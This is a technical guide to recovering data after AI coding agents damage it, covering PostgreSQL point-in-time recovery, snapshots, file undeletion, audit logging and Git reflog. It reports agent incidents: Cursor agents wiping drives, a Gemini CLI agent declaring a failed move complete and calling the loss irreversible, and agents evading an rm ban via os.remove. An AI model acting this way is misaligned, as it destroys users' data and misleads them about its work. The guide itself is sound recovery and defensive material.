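The shop now knows from its write-ahead log that transaction 81204 deleted 12,000 orders and committed at 10:15:07 UTC. With the log and the 02:00 backup, it can rebuild the database as it stood just before that commit. It should do this on a separate machine, because customers have placed and edited orders since then.

### Replaying the log up to a chosen point

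Point-in-time recovery (PITR) starts from a base backup, a copy of all the database's files that an administrator can make while the server is running. Because the files change during copying, some pages in the copy are newer than others. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, replaying the log corrects this, much as it does after a crash. An export made with `pg_dump` cannot be the starting point because it contains rows, while the log describes changes to specific places on pages.

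Since version 17, PostgreSQL has also supported incremental backups, which contain only the blocks that changed since an earlier backup. Restoring one requires every backup it builds on. According to Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026), the updates of 12 November 2026 fixed several bugs that could corrupt incremental backups. For an owner with both full and incremental backups from before that date, it is better to restore the last full backup and replay more of the log.

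The shop proceeds as follows:

1. It copies the files of the 02:00 backup to a second machine.
2. It gives that machine the archived log, plus the files from the damaged server's `pg_wal` directory, because the newest segment may not have reached the archive.
3. It writes the recovery settings and creates an empty file called `recovery.signal`, which tells PostgreSQL to start in recovery mode.
4. It starts the server, which fetches and applies one segment after another until it reaches the stopping point.

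Restoring to a separate machine is safer than restoring to a second directory on the live machine. If the log contains a command that created a tablespace outside the main data directory, replaying the log uses the original path and overwrites the live files there.

The shop's settings look like this:

```ini
restore_command = 'cp /evidence/archive/%f "%p"'
recovery_target_xid = '81204'
recovery_target_inclusive = off
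recovery_target_timeline = 'current'
recovery_target_action = 'pause'
archive_mode = off
```

The first line tells PostgreSQL how to fetch a segment. The last keeps the copy from adding its own log to the shop's archive.

### Choosing where to stop

PostgreSQL accepts one stopping rule at a time. The shop could use any of the first three rules below, or the fourth if someone had set it up in advance.

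| Stopping rule | Value for the shop | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | `recovery_target_xid = '81204'` | The log |
| Log position | `recovery_target_lsn = '3/5A1F07C8'` | The start of the COMMIT record |
| Time | `recovery_target_time = '2026-10-05 10:15:07.412086+00'` | The time in the COMMIT record |
| Named restore point | `recovery_target_name = 'before_agent'` | A call to `pg_create_restore_point()` before the damage |

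The `recovery_target_inclusive` setting applies to the first three and is on by default, so PostgreSQL stops just after the target. Each of these values would therefore produce a copy without the 12,000 orders. With the setting off, replay stops just before the COMMIT record.

By that point, the replay has already applied all 12,000 DELETE records, which come earlier in the log. Queries on the copy still return the orders, because the deletion has not committed. Pigsty's *How PITR Works* explains that PostgreSQL rolls back any transaction that had not committed at the target.

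Recovery to a transaction target includes the transactions that committed before the target, which may not be all those with lower numbers. PostgreSQL assigns numbers when transactions start, but transactions can commit in a different order. Transaction 81190 is missing from the copy if it committed at 10:16, after the target, while transaction 81210 is included if it committed at 10:14, before the target.

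Times are easier to get wrong. Rounding the commit time up to 10:15:08 includes the deletion, while rounding it down to 10:15:07 excludes both the deletion and anything else that committed in the 0.4 seconds before it.

PostgreSQL's documentation nevertheless says that only times and named restore points are "very usable" as targets, because no tool can accurately identify the right transaction. This advice seems out of date, since `pg_waldump` identified transaction 81204 and the pgDay Paris talk *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* (2023) recommends the program for targets that are hard to find.

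A named restore point avoids the search for a point to restore to. An owner can create one before each agent session, and it adds only a small record to the log. Restoring to it requires a base backup from before that point and all the log in between.

### Pausing before the copy accepts writes

When PostgreSQL reaches the target, it pauses by default and allows queries but no changes. The shop can then count its orders, which should total 50,000. A count of 38,000 would mean the replay had gone past the deletion.

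If the replay stopped too early, the shop can shut the server down, set a later target and restart. Replay cannot move backward, so if it went too far, the shop has to start again from the base backup. If the right moment is uncertain, it is quicker to begin with the earliest plausible one and step forward.

The function that ends the pause, `pg_wal_replay_resume()`, has a misleading name. Once the server has reached its target, calling the function ends recovery and opens the database for writing. The shop does not need to call it, because it can export the orders from the paused copy.

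PostgreSQL can shut the server down at the target instead of pausing. In *BUG #18006*, on the PostgreSQL mailing list, a user who had chosen this option complained that the next start replayed the log past the target. In the shop's case, that would delete the orders again.

### Timelines

If the shop had instead restored its live server in place, opened it for writing and noticed an hour later that the new orders were missing, it would need the log from after 10:15 to recover them.

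Opening the restored database for writing would have started timeline 2. The names of its log files begin with 00000002, so they do not overwrite the old ones. The shop could restore the 02:00 backup again, choose timeline 1 and replay to 11:00, which would recover the 310 new orders and 45 edits. It would need the last log files from before the first restore, which may exist only in a copy of the old `pg_wal` directory.

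By default, PostgreSQL follows the latest timeline in the archive, so a second attempt would follow timeline 2. That timeline branched off before the deletion committed, so the replay would never reach transaction 81204. The `current` setting in the shop's configuration keeps the replay on the backup's timeline.

Each new timeline comes with a small text file that records where it branched off and why. If the shop had opened its copy for writing, the file `00000002.history` would contain a line like this:

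```text
1    3/5A1F07C8    before transaction 81204
```

Timeline history files are worth reading before any restore because they show whether someone has already attempted one and where that attempt stopped. The numbers in their names are hexadecimal. In the pgDay Paris slides, `00000013.history` belongs to timeline 19, so entering 13 in the settings would select the wrong timeline. PostgreSQL accepts `0x13` for this reason.

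### Merging the lost orders into the live table

The shop now has two incomplete tables. The copy lacks everything since 10:15:07, and the live table lacks the deleted orders.

| Orders | Restored copy | Live table | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted by transaction 81204 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Survived, not edited since | 37,955 | 37,955 | 37,955 |
| Survived, edited since | 45 (old versions) | 45 (new versions) | 45 (new versions) |
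| Placed since | 0 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 50,000 | 38,310 | 50,310 |

An in-place restore would return the live table to the state shown in the first column, losing 355 legitimate changes. A quick check could easily miss the loss, because the table would contain 50,000 orders, the number everyone remembers from before the incident. The restore would also return every other table and database on the server to its state at 10:15:07.

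Instead, the shop exports the orders from the paused copy, loads them into a new table called `orders_before` in the live database, and copies over only the missing ones:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders
SELECT b.* FROM orders_before b
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders o WHERE o.id = b.id);
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
COMMIT;
```

PostgreSQL should report 12,000 inserted rows and then a total of 50,310. It is best to run the commands one at a time and type ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT if either number is different.

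This statement leaves existing rows unchanged, so it preserves the 45 edits. A common variant also updates rows that exist in both tables, which would replace those edits with the old versions.

If the table has triggers (actions that the database runs automatically after a change), the INSERT may set them off 12,000 times. A trigger that reduces the stock for each new order would reduce it a second time for the old orders. `ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE TRIGGER USER` switches these triggers off but leaves the foreign-key checks on.

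### Orders that should stay deleted

In the shop's log, all 12,000 deletions belong to transaction 81204. If the application also deleted cancelled orders, and 20 customers had each cancelled a surviving order between 10:15 and 11:00, the statement above would insert 12,020 rows and wrongly restore those 20 orders.

The shop can use the paused copy to separate the two groups. After exporting the 50,000 orders, it shuts the copy down, changes `recovery_target_inclusive` to on and restarts it. The replay continues through the COMMIT record and stops again, leaving 38,000 orders in the copy. Transaction 81204 deleted every exported order that is now missing from the copy, so those orders belong back in the live table. The 20 cancelled orders are still in the copy, so they were deleted later and should stay deleted.

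The same method works when an agent has overwritten values instead of deleting rows. Suppose a price was 40 before the transaction and 0 after it. If the live table still has 0, the shop can put 40 back. If it has 35, someone has probably corrected the price since, and a person has to decide which value is right.

A customer who found an order missing at 10:30 may have placed it again, so the 310 new orders can contain duplicates of restored ones. Comparing customers and products finds the likely pairs. Other customers may have written to the shop to cancel an order that was no longer in the database, and those cancellations would appear only in the shop's inbox.

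### Foreign keys and sequences

A foreign key requires a value in one table to match a row in another. For example, each order must belong to an existing customer. If a customer has closed their account since the deletion, inserting that customer's old order fails, and PostgreSQL rejects the whole statement, including the other 11,999 orders. The shop should set such orders aside and decide about them separately. Turning off the check would allow them to be inserted, but PostgreSQL would not validate them after the check was turned back on. The closed account may also be a reason not to restore the customer's details.

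In this example, the transaction changed no other table. If deleting an order had also deleted its items, the shop would have to restore the orders first and then the items, because each item refers to an order. Some foreign keys instead keep the dependent rows and clear their references. A table of support tickets might then keep all its rows but no longer show which order each ticket was about. Restoring the orders wouldn't reconnect the tickets, so the shop would also have to export the tickets table from the same paused copy as `orders_before` and copy the old references from it.

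A sequence is the counter that provides the number for each new order. The merge needs no change to the live sequence, which is already past the numbers of the 310 new orders. Copying the sequence from the restored copy would set it back, and later orders would fail because their numbers were already taken.

An in-place restore also sets the sequence back, which causes a less visible problem. Customers who ordered after the restore could receive numbers that already appeared in confirmation e-mails and payment records for the 310 lost orders, so two different purchases would share a number.

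If a tool has dropped and recreated the table, the live sequence normally starts again at 1. The first 310 new orders then have numbers 1 to 310, the same as the oldest lost orders. The merge statement would skip those 310 old orders without an error, but the owner could detect the problem from the count of inserted rows, which would be 49,690 instead of the expected 50,000. To prevent this, the shop would have to renumber the new orders and update everything that refers to them before merging.

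### Reading the past through a branch

Setting up a second server takes time, and a large database may take hours to copy and replay. Some hosting providers keep old versions of the data in a form they can open directly.

Landgraf and Soto (2025) explain in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* that Neon stores every change as a difference from what was there before, an approach called copy-on-write. When a transaction deletes an order on page 96, Neon stores the change to that page and keeps the earlier version. A branch that starts just before the deletion reads the earlier version, while the live database reads the later one. Neon stores unchanged pages only once, so creating the branch requires no copying.

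Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots* describes how to do this through its API. The snapshot request accepts either a timestamp or a log position. If the restore request's `finalize_restore` option is off, Neon creates a preview branch with its own address and leaves the live database unchanged. The shop could count and export its 50,000 orders from the preview branch.

With the option on, Neon creates the new branch and moves the live database's address to it, so applications connect to the restored data without changes to their settings. The previous live branch remains, with "(old)" added to its name. Neon recommends deleting it after verifying the restore, to save storage costs. After an incident, that branch may be the only place with the 355 later changes, so it should stay until someone has merged them.

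The move takes a moment, and connections made before it finishes still reach the old data. Someone who counted the orders too soon would find 38,310 and might conclude the restore had failed. Neon's guide says to wait until the interface shows that every operation has finished.

Landgraf and Soto's demonstration takes a snapshot after every prompt to the agent. According to Neon's guide, updated in December 2025, paid plans include 10 snapshots, so a platform that does this has to delete old ones or ask for a higher limit. A snapshot taken at the end of the last prompt also lacks any changes customers made between then and the damage. Restoring to a timestamp gets closer to the moment before the damage, if Neon still has the history for that time.

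### How much data a backup schedule puts at risk

Restoring a daily backup loses everything written between the backup and the damage, which can be almost 24 hours of work. Point-in-time recovery (PITR) can keep all of that work by stopping just before the damage.

The shop's 02:00 backup alone would have been enough for the `orders` table, but only because nobody happened to change the table before 10:15. The shop took 310 orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 413 an hour. At that rate, a 24-hour-old backup would be missing about 9,900 orders.

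PITR can also lose data if the server's disk is destroyed, because the unfinished log segment is not in the archive yet. The `archive_timeout` setting makes the server close the segment after a fixed time, and about a minute is reasonable, according to PostgreSQL's documentation. The shop takes about seven orders in that time. After a bad command on a working server, this loss is avoidable because the segment is still in `pg_wal`.

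Daily backups have the advantage that each is complete. One missing log segment can make every later moment unreachable until the next base backup, whereas a missing daily backup costs one day. Replit offers both for production databases:

| | PITR | Daily backups |
|---|---|---|
| Restore points | Any second in the window | One a day |
| Default | On, with a 7-day window | Off |
| Retention on the Core plan | 6 hours to 7 days | 7 days |
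| Retention on Pro, Teams and Enterprise | 6 hours to 28 days | 7, 14 or 28 days |
| Data replaced by a restore | No way forward again | Kept, but only Replit's support staff can bring it back |

With the shortest window, the shop would have until 16:15 to act on a deletion made at 10:15. If an owner moves to the Core plan, Replit cuts any longer window to seven days, so it is best to finish the recovery before downgrading.

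The daily backups may also have gaps. Neon archives a production database after 24 hours without access, and Replit then skips backups of that database until someone connects again. Replit says such a gap does not by itself indicate data loss.

After a PITR restore, Replit does not let the owner go forward to a later moment, so the advice for a paused PostgreSQL server is reversed. The owner should first try the latest moment that is likely to be free of damage, and go earlier only if the damage is still there. Before the first attempt, the owner has to export anything written since the incident, which in the shop's case means the 310 new orders and the current versions of the 45 edited ones.

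### When a restore goes wrong

A restore can fail with an error, or finish normally and produce the wrong data. The counts in this table are for the shop.

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the archive before the target | Fatal error that recovery ended before reaching its target | Look for the missing segment in copies of `pg_wal` |
| Target later than the last commit in the log | The same error | Choose an earlier target, or remove the target to replay everything |
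| Target earlier than the end of the base backup | Fatal error that the stopping point comes before a consistent state | Start from an older backup |
| Damaged log file | The replay halts and the server does not start | Find another copy of the file, or stop before it |
| Wrong time zone | Often no error | Compare the last replayed commit with the log |
| Target just after the damage | No error, and 38,000 orders instead of 50,000 | Start again from the base backup |

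PostgreSQL cannot distinguish a gap in the archive from its end. It requests segments in order and treats the log as finished when the `restore_command` reports a missing file. A failed network connection can have the same effect if the command reports it the same way, so it is worth retrying before concluding that a segment is lost.

PostgreSQL has raised this error only since version 13. In earlier versions, a server that did not reach the recovery target opened for writing "without further notice", according to *Fail if recovery target is not reached* on the PostgreSQL mailing list. Someone restoring an older server could therefore believe the restore had worked even though the database ended well before the target.

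If a restore fails because the log ends before the target time, that doesn't prove anything is missing. A user reported to the PostgreSQL mailing list that a restore which had worked in version 12 now failed. The target was 09:28, but the log ended at 09:27:20. The reply was that a user who wants everything in the log should set no target.

When a recovery starts, PostgreSQL looks for a timeline history file that often does not exist. The resulting error message is harmless. In the log in *BUG #18006*, for example, `cp` could not find `00000002.history`, and the recovery then continued normally.

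Time zone mistakes are harder to notice. Replit's restore dialog uses the owner's local time, while the shop's log gives the commit in UTC. An owner in Stockholm who copied 10:15:07 from the log into the dialog would restore the database to 08:15:07 UTC. The restore would look correct because the `orders` table, which nobody had changed since 02:00, would have exactly 50,000 rows. But every other table would have lost two more hours of work.

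PostgreSQL's own setting accepts a numeric offset such as `+00`, which avoids the ambiguity. It also accepts full names such as `Europe/Helsinki`, but normally not abbreviations such as EEST. If the value contains no zone, PostgreSQL uses the server's configured time zone, which may differ on the second machine.

Counting the rows of one table is therefore too weak a check. On the paused copy, the function `pg_last_xact_replay_timestamp()` returns the time of the last transaction that PostgreSQL replayed. In the shop's case, this should be just before 10:15:07 UTC and match the time of the last COMMIT or ABORT record before the one for transaction 81204. PostgreSQL 19, released on 19 November 2026, also has a `pg_stat_recovery` view for following a recovery, according to *PostgreSQL 19 正式发布* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

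## Recovering deleted and overwritten files

Ordinary files rarely have a log like the one the shop used to rebuild its orders, so recovering them means finding a surviving copy of their contents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed public reports of agents misusing file systems. In the 207 reports of actual harm or a working attack, overwriting and other bad writes (44%) were slightly more common than deletion (39%). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable. That figure includes leaked passwords, and people are more likely to post about a loss they couldn't repair, so the share of lost files that can't be recovered is probably lower.

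### What deleting, moving and overwriting leave behind

Commands that lose data differ in what they do to a file's name, its inode (the record of its metadata and block locations) and its contents. In the table, `report.txt` is the file to recover.

| Action | Name | Inode | Old contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm report.txt` | Gone | Freed | In freed blocks |
| `mv draft.txt report.txt` | Leads to the draft's inode | The old report's inode is freed | In freed blocks |
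| `echo new > report.txt` | Unchanged | Same inode, new size and time | In freed blocks, unless the new text reuses them |
| Writing over part of `report.txt` without emptying it first | Unchanged | Same inode, new time | Gone on ext4 and NTFS, in freed blocks on ZFS, Btrfs and APFS |

The last row differs because ZFS, Btrfs and APFS normally write changed data to new blocks, while ext4 (the usual Linux file system) and NTFS (the usual Windows one) overwrite the old ones.

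A move within one file system changes only names, so it is fast and leaves the contents in place. A move to another disk copies the file and then deletes the original. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a Cursor user reports that an agent correctly moved a folder to drive D: and then tried to delete the empty source folder. A quoting mistake changed the target to C:\, and the command deleted about 200 GB.

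The user says that free space fell from about 400 GB to about 200 GB. Deleting files should increase free space, so these figures probably describe used space. Free space is worth checking after any mass deletion, because if it hardly rises, a snapshot or a running program may still be holding the deleted data.

Deleting a file in Windows Explorer normally moves it to the Recycle Bin. The command in this case, `rmdir /s /q`, bypasses the bin, as another Cursor user notes in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*. An empty Recycle Bin is therefore not evidence that the files never existed.

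### Where to look, from most to least reliable

| Source | Contents | Names and folders | Time of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Yes | Yes | Only that it came after the snapshot |
| Backup | Yes | Yes | Only that it came after the backup |
| File still open in a program | Yes, for that file | Usually | No |
| ext4 journal | Rarely | Sometimes | Approximate |
| NTFS change journal | No | Yes | Yes |
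| Carving from raw blocks | Sometimes | No | No |

Snapshots are the first place to look because they hold complete files under their original names and are often only minutes or hours old. On ZFS, each snapshot appears as a read-only folder under `.zfs/snapshot`, and files can be copied out of it as usual. A Btrfs snapshot is also a folder, but its location depends on the tool that made it. If Time Machine is on, macOS makes hourly APFS snapshots and keeps them for about a day. `tmutil listlocalsnapshots /` lists them.

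Windows calls its snapshots shadow copies. Running `vssadmin list shadows` as an administrator lists them, though many personal computers have few or none. Windows keeps them in a protected folder that an ordinary `rmdir` cannot access, so they can survive a command that deletes everything else on the drive. The user who lost C:\ reinstalled Windows, which can destroy any shadow copies on that drive. It is safer to look for them first, either by removing the disk or by starting the computer from a USB stick.

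A snapshot may not include every folder in a volume. If a folder inside a Btrfs volume is a separate subvolume, the snapshot shows it as empty. ZFS takes a separate snapshot of each dataset, and leaves out the datasets nested inside it unless someone requests a recursive snapshot. An empty folder in a snapshot can therefore mean that the snapshot never covered its contents.

ZFS snapshots preserved a Gemini CLI user's Git history around early 2026, after Google's command-line agent deleted the only local copy. kingarrrt reports in *agent deletes user's .git* that the agent renamed a `.git` folder to `.git.bak` as a backup while repairing a broken Git setup. After the repair, it mistook the backup for a temporary file and deleted it. If the latest snapshot was older than the rename, the folder would appear there as `.git`, and a search for `.git.bak` would have found nothing.

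Backups hold the same kind of evidence but are usually older. A folder synchronised with another computer is a poor substitute for a backup because, like a database replica, it may repeat the deletion.

### Files that a program still has open

According to the manual page *unlink(2)*, Linux keeps a deleted file's contents until the last program using the file closes it, so a log file or a dataset can be complete on disk without appearing in any folder. Two commands find it and copy it out:

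```sh
lsof +L1
cp /proc/4121/fd/7 /evidence/customers.csv
```

The first command lists open files that no longer have a name, with the process ID and file descriptor for each. The second uses those numbers, here 4121 and 7, to copy the file's contents to another disk.

This also works when a move has replaced the original with another file, because the program still has the old inode open. It does not work after `echo new > report.txt`, because that command overwrites the contents of the same inode the program has open.

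Windows usually refuses to delete a file that a program is using. In *Agent wiped D*, a Cursor user describes an agent that could not delete an application because it was still running. The agent then tried `rmdir /s /q`, again with faulty quoting, and wiped about 80 GB from drive D:. Folders in use by running programs survived. Folders that survive such a loss may only have been in use at the time, so they are weak evidence of which folder the agent meant to delete.

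### What the journals show

When ext4 deletes a file, it clears the inode's list of block locations. The contents may still be on the disk, but the inode no longer records where. The journal stores copies of whole metadata blocks, so it may hold an older copy of the inode that still includes the list. Recovery programs such as `ext4magic` search the journal for these copies.

Tools that recover deleted files from the file system journal succeed only if something changed the file's inode, or a neighbouring one in the same block, shortly before the deletion. The journal usually takes up a gigabyte or less, so a busy server can overwrite the useful part within minutes.

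NTFS keeps a longer record, the change journal, mainly so that backup and search programs can find changed files without scanning the whole disk. Each entry gives a file's name, its parent folder, the time and one or more reasons, such as "file delete", "data truncation" or "rename: new name". On an ordinary PC, the journal can go back days or weeks. An administrator can print it with `fsutil usn readjournal C:`.

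The change journal can prove that `contract.pdf` existed and was deleted at 14:32, but it can't be used to recover the file's contents. It is still useful for checking an agent's account of what it did. If an agent says it deleted three temporary files and the journal lists 4,000 deletions in the same minute, either the account is wrong or another program was also deleting files.

NTFS also makes undeletion easier than ext4 does. It marks a deleted file's metadata record as free but leaves the list of block locations in place until a new file reuses the record, so a recovery program can restore the name and contents together as long as the blocks still hold the old data.

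### Carving and TRIM

Carving ignores the file system and searches the raw disk for the byte patterns that files start with. JPEG images, for example, start with the bytes FF D8 FF. When a carving program such as PhotoRec finds one of these patterns, it copies the data from there until it reaches an end marker or data that doesn't fit the file's format.

Files recovered by carving have no names, dates or folders. If the file system had split a file across distant blocks, carving may return only the first part. Source code is particularly hard to carve because plain text has no distinctive beginning, so searching the disk image for a phrase known to be in the lost file, such as an unusual function name, often works better. After a loss of 80 or 200 GB, sorting the results could take longer than redoing some of the work.

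On a solid-state disk, carving usually finds nothing. Flash memory cannot overwrite a used page in place, so the drive writes new data elsewhere and later erases old pages in large groups. It keeps a table that maps the operating system's block numbers to physical locations. Once the operating system sends a TRIM command listing freed blocks, the drive can remove those blocks from the table, and most drives then return zeros when they are read.

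The old data may remain in the flash chips for a while, but a recovery program can't read it, because the program can only read data by block number and the old data no longer has one. Reading the chips directly requires a specialist laboratory, and on many drives the data in the chips is encrypted.

Windows and macOS normally send TRIM commands at or soon after deletion, whereas many Linux systems send them once a week. Some USB enclosures never pass the commands on, so recovery from an external disk is worth trying. NTFS stores very small files, up to roughly 700 bytes, inside their metadata records, which TRIM does not clear. A short settings file can therefore survive even when larger deleted files read as zeros.

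### Finding the process responsible

Neither journal names the program that made a change. Audit tools do, but they record only what happens after someone has configured them. On Linux, this rule makes the audit system record every write, rename and deletion under one folder:

```sh
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/shop \
  -F perm=wa -k agent-files
```

`ausearch -k agent-files -i` later prints the records. Shortened, a deletion looks like this:

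```text
time=14:32:39 syscall=unlinkat success=yes pid=5210 ppid=5209
auid=maria exe=/usr/bin/rm name=/srv/shop/docs/contract.pdf
```

An agent normally runs under its owner's account, so the name "maria" does not show whether Maria or her agent deleted the contract. The parent process, 5209, is more useful. If it is a shell that the agent's harness started, the deletion came through the agent. Process 5209 may have ended before anyone looks, so tracing the chain of parent processes requires a second rule that records every program start.

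Recording system calls also catches deletions that rules based only on command names can miss. Zhong and colleagues found that agents could get around a ban on `rm` by deleting files another way, such as with Python's `os.remove`. Both make the same kind of system call, so the rule above records both.

Windows can log which account and program deleted a file if an administrator has enabled file auditing and marked the folder for it. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, can also be set to keep a copy of each deleted file.

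*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a harness that logs each file operation with the time and the file's earlier content. The log covers only operations made with the agent's own file tools, so it misses files the agent deletes by running `rm` in a shell. The agent may therefore have deleted files even if the log contains no deletions.

### Comparing a snapshot with the current files

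The agent may have changed files that nobody has missed yet. Comparing a snapshot from before the damage with one of the damaged state produces a full list, and using two snapshots means that nothing changes during the comparison. On ZFS, with the earlier snapshot called `before`, the procedure is:

```sh
zfs snapshot tank/shop@after
cd /tank/shop/.zfs/snapshot
diff -rq --no-dereference before after > /evidence/changes.txt
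```

`diff` compares the contents of every file, so it also finds an overwritten file whose size and date look the same. Suppose it writes this:

```text
Files before/config/prices.csv and after/config/prices.csv differ
Only in before/docs: contract.pdf
Only in after/docs: summary.md
Only in before: photos
Only in before/src: convert.py
Only in after/src: parse.py
```

Lines that begin "Only in before" are missing files, "Only in after" marks new ones, and "differ" marks changed ones. Two lines need a closer look. `photos` was a whole folder, and `diff` lists a missing folder once however many files it held. Running `find before/photos -type f | wc -l` counts them, and in this example gives 214. The disappearance of `convert.py` may be a rename, which comparing its checksum with that of `parse.py` can test:

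```sh
sha256sum before/src/convert.py after/src/parse.py
```

The two checksums match, so the agent, or someone else, only renamed the file or left an identical copy. The corrected list is:

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Deleted | `docs/contract.pdf` and 214 files in `photos` |
| Changed | `config/prices.csv` |
| Added | `docs/summary.md` |
| Renamed | `src/convert.py` to `src/parse.py` |

The deleted files can be restored directly with `cp -an`, which keeps their dates and does not overwrite anything. A person has to compare the two versions of `prices.csv`, in case someone has corrected a price since. Files created and lost between the two snapshots appear in neither, so people who were working then should check their own folders.

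On ZFS, `zfs diff` produces a similar list much faster and also recognises renames. On other systems, the ordinary `diff` command can compare any two folders, including a mounted backup and a copy of the live files.

Comparing two snapshots shows only the combined result of everything that happened between them. YoloFS, an experimental file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets an agent inspect the effects of each command and return to an earlier state. It also keeps all changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and only the user's review could have caught them.

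### The Gemini CLI incident of July 2025

A few days after the Replit incident, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, lost files while trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer. He described himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer, according to Slashdot. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database dates the loss to 21 July 2025.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that the agent correctly said it could not rename a folder it was using, and proposed creating the new folder first. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, who read the transcript, gives the sequence that followed:

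1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent treated it as successful.
2. It ran commands to move the files there.
3. It listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete.

Gupta then looked for the new folder and could not find it.

He published an explanation that many reports repeated. The Windows `move` command also renames files. If `..\new` does not exist, `move notes.txt ..\new` moves `notes.txt` to the parent folder and renames it `new`. A second command, `move app.py ..\new`, then replaces that file with `app.py`. Each later move overwrites the previous file in the same way, so only the last one is left.

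This can happen, but the evidence that it happened to Gupta is weak. Microsoft's documentation says that `move` prompts before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script, though the agent's harness may have run its commands in a way that suppressed the prompt. The agent also moved all the files at once with a wildcard. In a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, one commenter says that Windows then stops with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", while another says that it creates the missing folder. These accounts conflict, but the files would not overwrite each other in either case. Anyone with a Windows computer could quickly test this.

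It is also unclear whether the agent ran Command Prompt's `move` or PowerShell's. In PowerShell, `move` is an alias for `Move-Item`, as tldr's *move* notes. `Move-Item` reports an error instead of replacing an existing file, unless the user adds `-Force`. The AI Incident Database links to what it calls a purported record of the "full powershell conversation", but Gupta may have started Gemini CLI from PowerShell while the agent's commands ran in the older Command Prompt.

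The strongest objection to the overwriting explanation is that the last file is missing. If each file had replaced the one before, a file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have remained in the parent folder, but a commenter in the frontpage copy points out that the transcript's listings show no such file. The explanation also doesn't account for the subfolders, which the wildcard left behind and the agent then tried to move one at a time. Windows does not let a folder replace a file in this way.

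The agent could have avoided this by running `dir ..` after the first command and moving the files only if the listing showed the new folder, marked `<DIR>`. Ending the destination with a backslash, as in `move notes.txt ..\new\`, also helps, because the command then fails if the folder does not exist. The agent checked only the source folder, which would look empty whether the files had moved, overwritten each other or disappeared.

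The same listing would have been useful afterwards:

| `dir ..` shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A folder with the new name | The move worked, and the files are inside |
| A file with the new name | Files overwrote each other, and the last one survives |
| Neither | The files went elsewhere, or something else removed them |

In its final message, the agent wrote that its commands had sent the files "to an unknown location" and that it was not allowed to search outside the project folder. It then called the loss irreversible, although the files might still have been intact and it had been unable to check where its commands had pointed.

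Nobody has independently verified what happened to the files. Gupta wrote that he had almost no knowledge of how the Windows command worked and that an AI had helped write his analysis. Vanlightly notes that the post has since been deleted, and no published account includes an examination of the disk.

The NTFS change journal would probably have settled the question. If Gupta's explanation was right, it would have contained a pattern like this one, shown with invented names for the original files:

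```text
Reason              Name                   Folder
Rename: old name    notes.txt              claude-code-experiments
Rename: new name    anuraag_xyz project    Desktop
File delete         anuraag_xyz project    Desktop
Rename: old name    app.py                 claude-code-experiments
Rename: new name    anuraag_xyz project    Desktop
```

In the third line, `app.py` replaces the file that used to be `notes.txt`. If the files had been moved to another folder instead, the journal would have contained renames but no deletions, and the parent folder in each entry would have shown where to find them.

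## Git history and agent checkpoints as a record of changed files

If Gupta had committed his files to Git and pushed them to a server, he could have recovered them from there, wherever the `move` commands sent the local copies. Git often still has work that its ordinary commands no longer list. Coding agents also save their own checkpoints, which a user can restore in a few clicks. Both Git and these checkpoints leave out certain files, often without warning.

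### How Git stores a file

When someone runs `git add prices.csv`, Git saves the file's contents as an object in the project's hidden `.git` folder. The object's name is a hash, a long number calculated from the contents:

name = SHA-1("blob " + size in bytes + a zero byte + contents)

The same contents always produce the same name, and changing one character changes the name. For example, a file that contains only the line "test content" always becomes an object whose name starts with d670460.

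Git stores a file's contents, without its name, in an object called a blob. The names are in trees, which are objects that list the contents of a folder. A commit is an object that contains the hash of the tree for the project's top folder, the hash of the previous commit, an author, a date and a message. A branch such as `main` is a name for the hash of its latest commit.

Most Git commands that seem to erase history only change what a branch points to, and the old objects stay on disk until garbage collection removes them.

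| Action | What it does | Where to find the old commits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reset | Points the branch at another commit and makes the tracked files match it | Local reflog |
| Deleting a branch | Removes the branch's name and its reflog | Reflog of HEAD, if anyone had checked the branch out on that machine |
| Rebase | Makes new versions of the commits and points the branch at them | Local reflog |
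| Forced push | Replaces the branch on the server | Any copy of the repository that already had them, and sometimes the server |

### Finding lost commits

The reflog is a local list of the commits that HEAD (the commit currently checked out) and each branch have pointed to. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates its use on a repository with five commits. After a hard reset to the third commit, `git log` no longer shows the last two, but `git reflog` still lists both. The newest entry, `HEAD@{0}`, is the reset, and the one before it, `HEAD@{1}`, is the later of the two lost commits (`ab1afef`).

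The command `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` brings back both commits, because the later one contains the hash of the earlier one. Creating a branch is also safer than a second hard reset, because it changes no files.

The guide then covers the case where the reflog is also deleted. Running `git fsck --full` checks every stored object, and the output includes "dangling commit ab1afef…", meaning nothing else points to this commit. Creating a new branch at that commit recovers it as before.

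`git fsck` can give misleading results while the reflog still exists. According to Git's documentation, the command treats commits in the reflog as still in use unless the user adds `--no-reflogs`. An agent could therefore run it after a hard reset, see no dangling commits and wrongly report that nothing had survived.

Wizard Zines' *the reflog* notes that the reflog also doesn't help recover a dropped stash (uncommitted changes that someone had set aside). But Git normally prints the hash when it drops a stash or deletes a branch, as in "Deleted branch returns (was 7be41c2)". Searching the agent's transcript for the hash may therefore be the quickest way to find the lost work.

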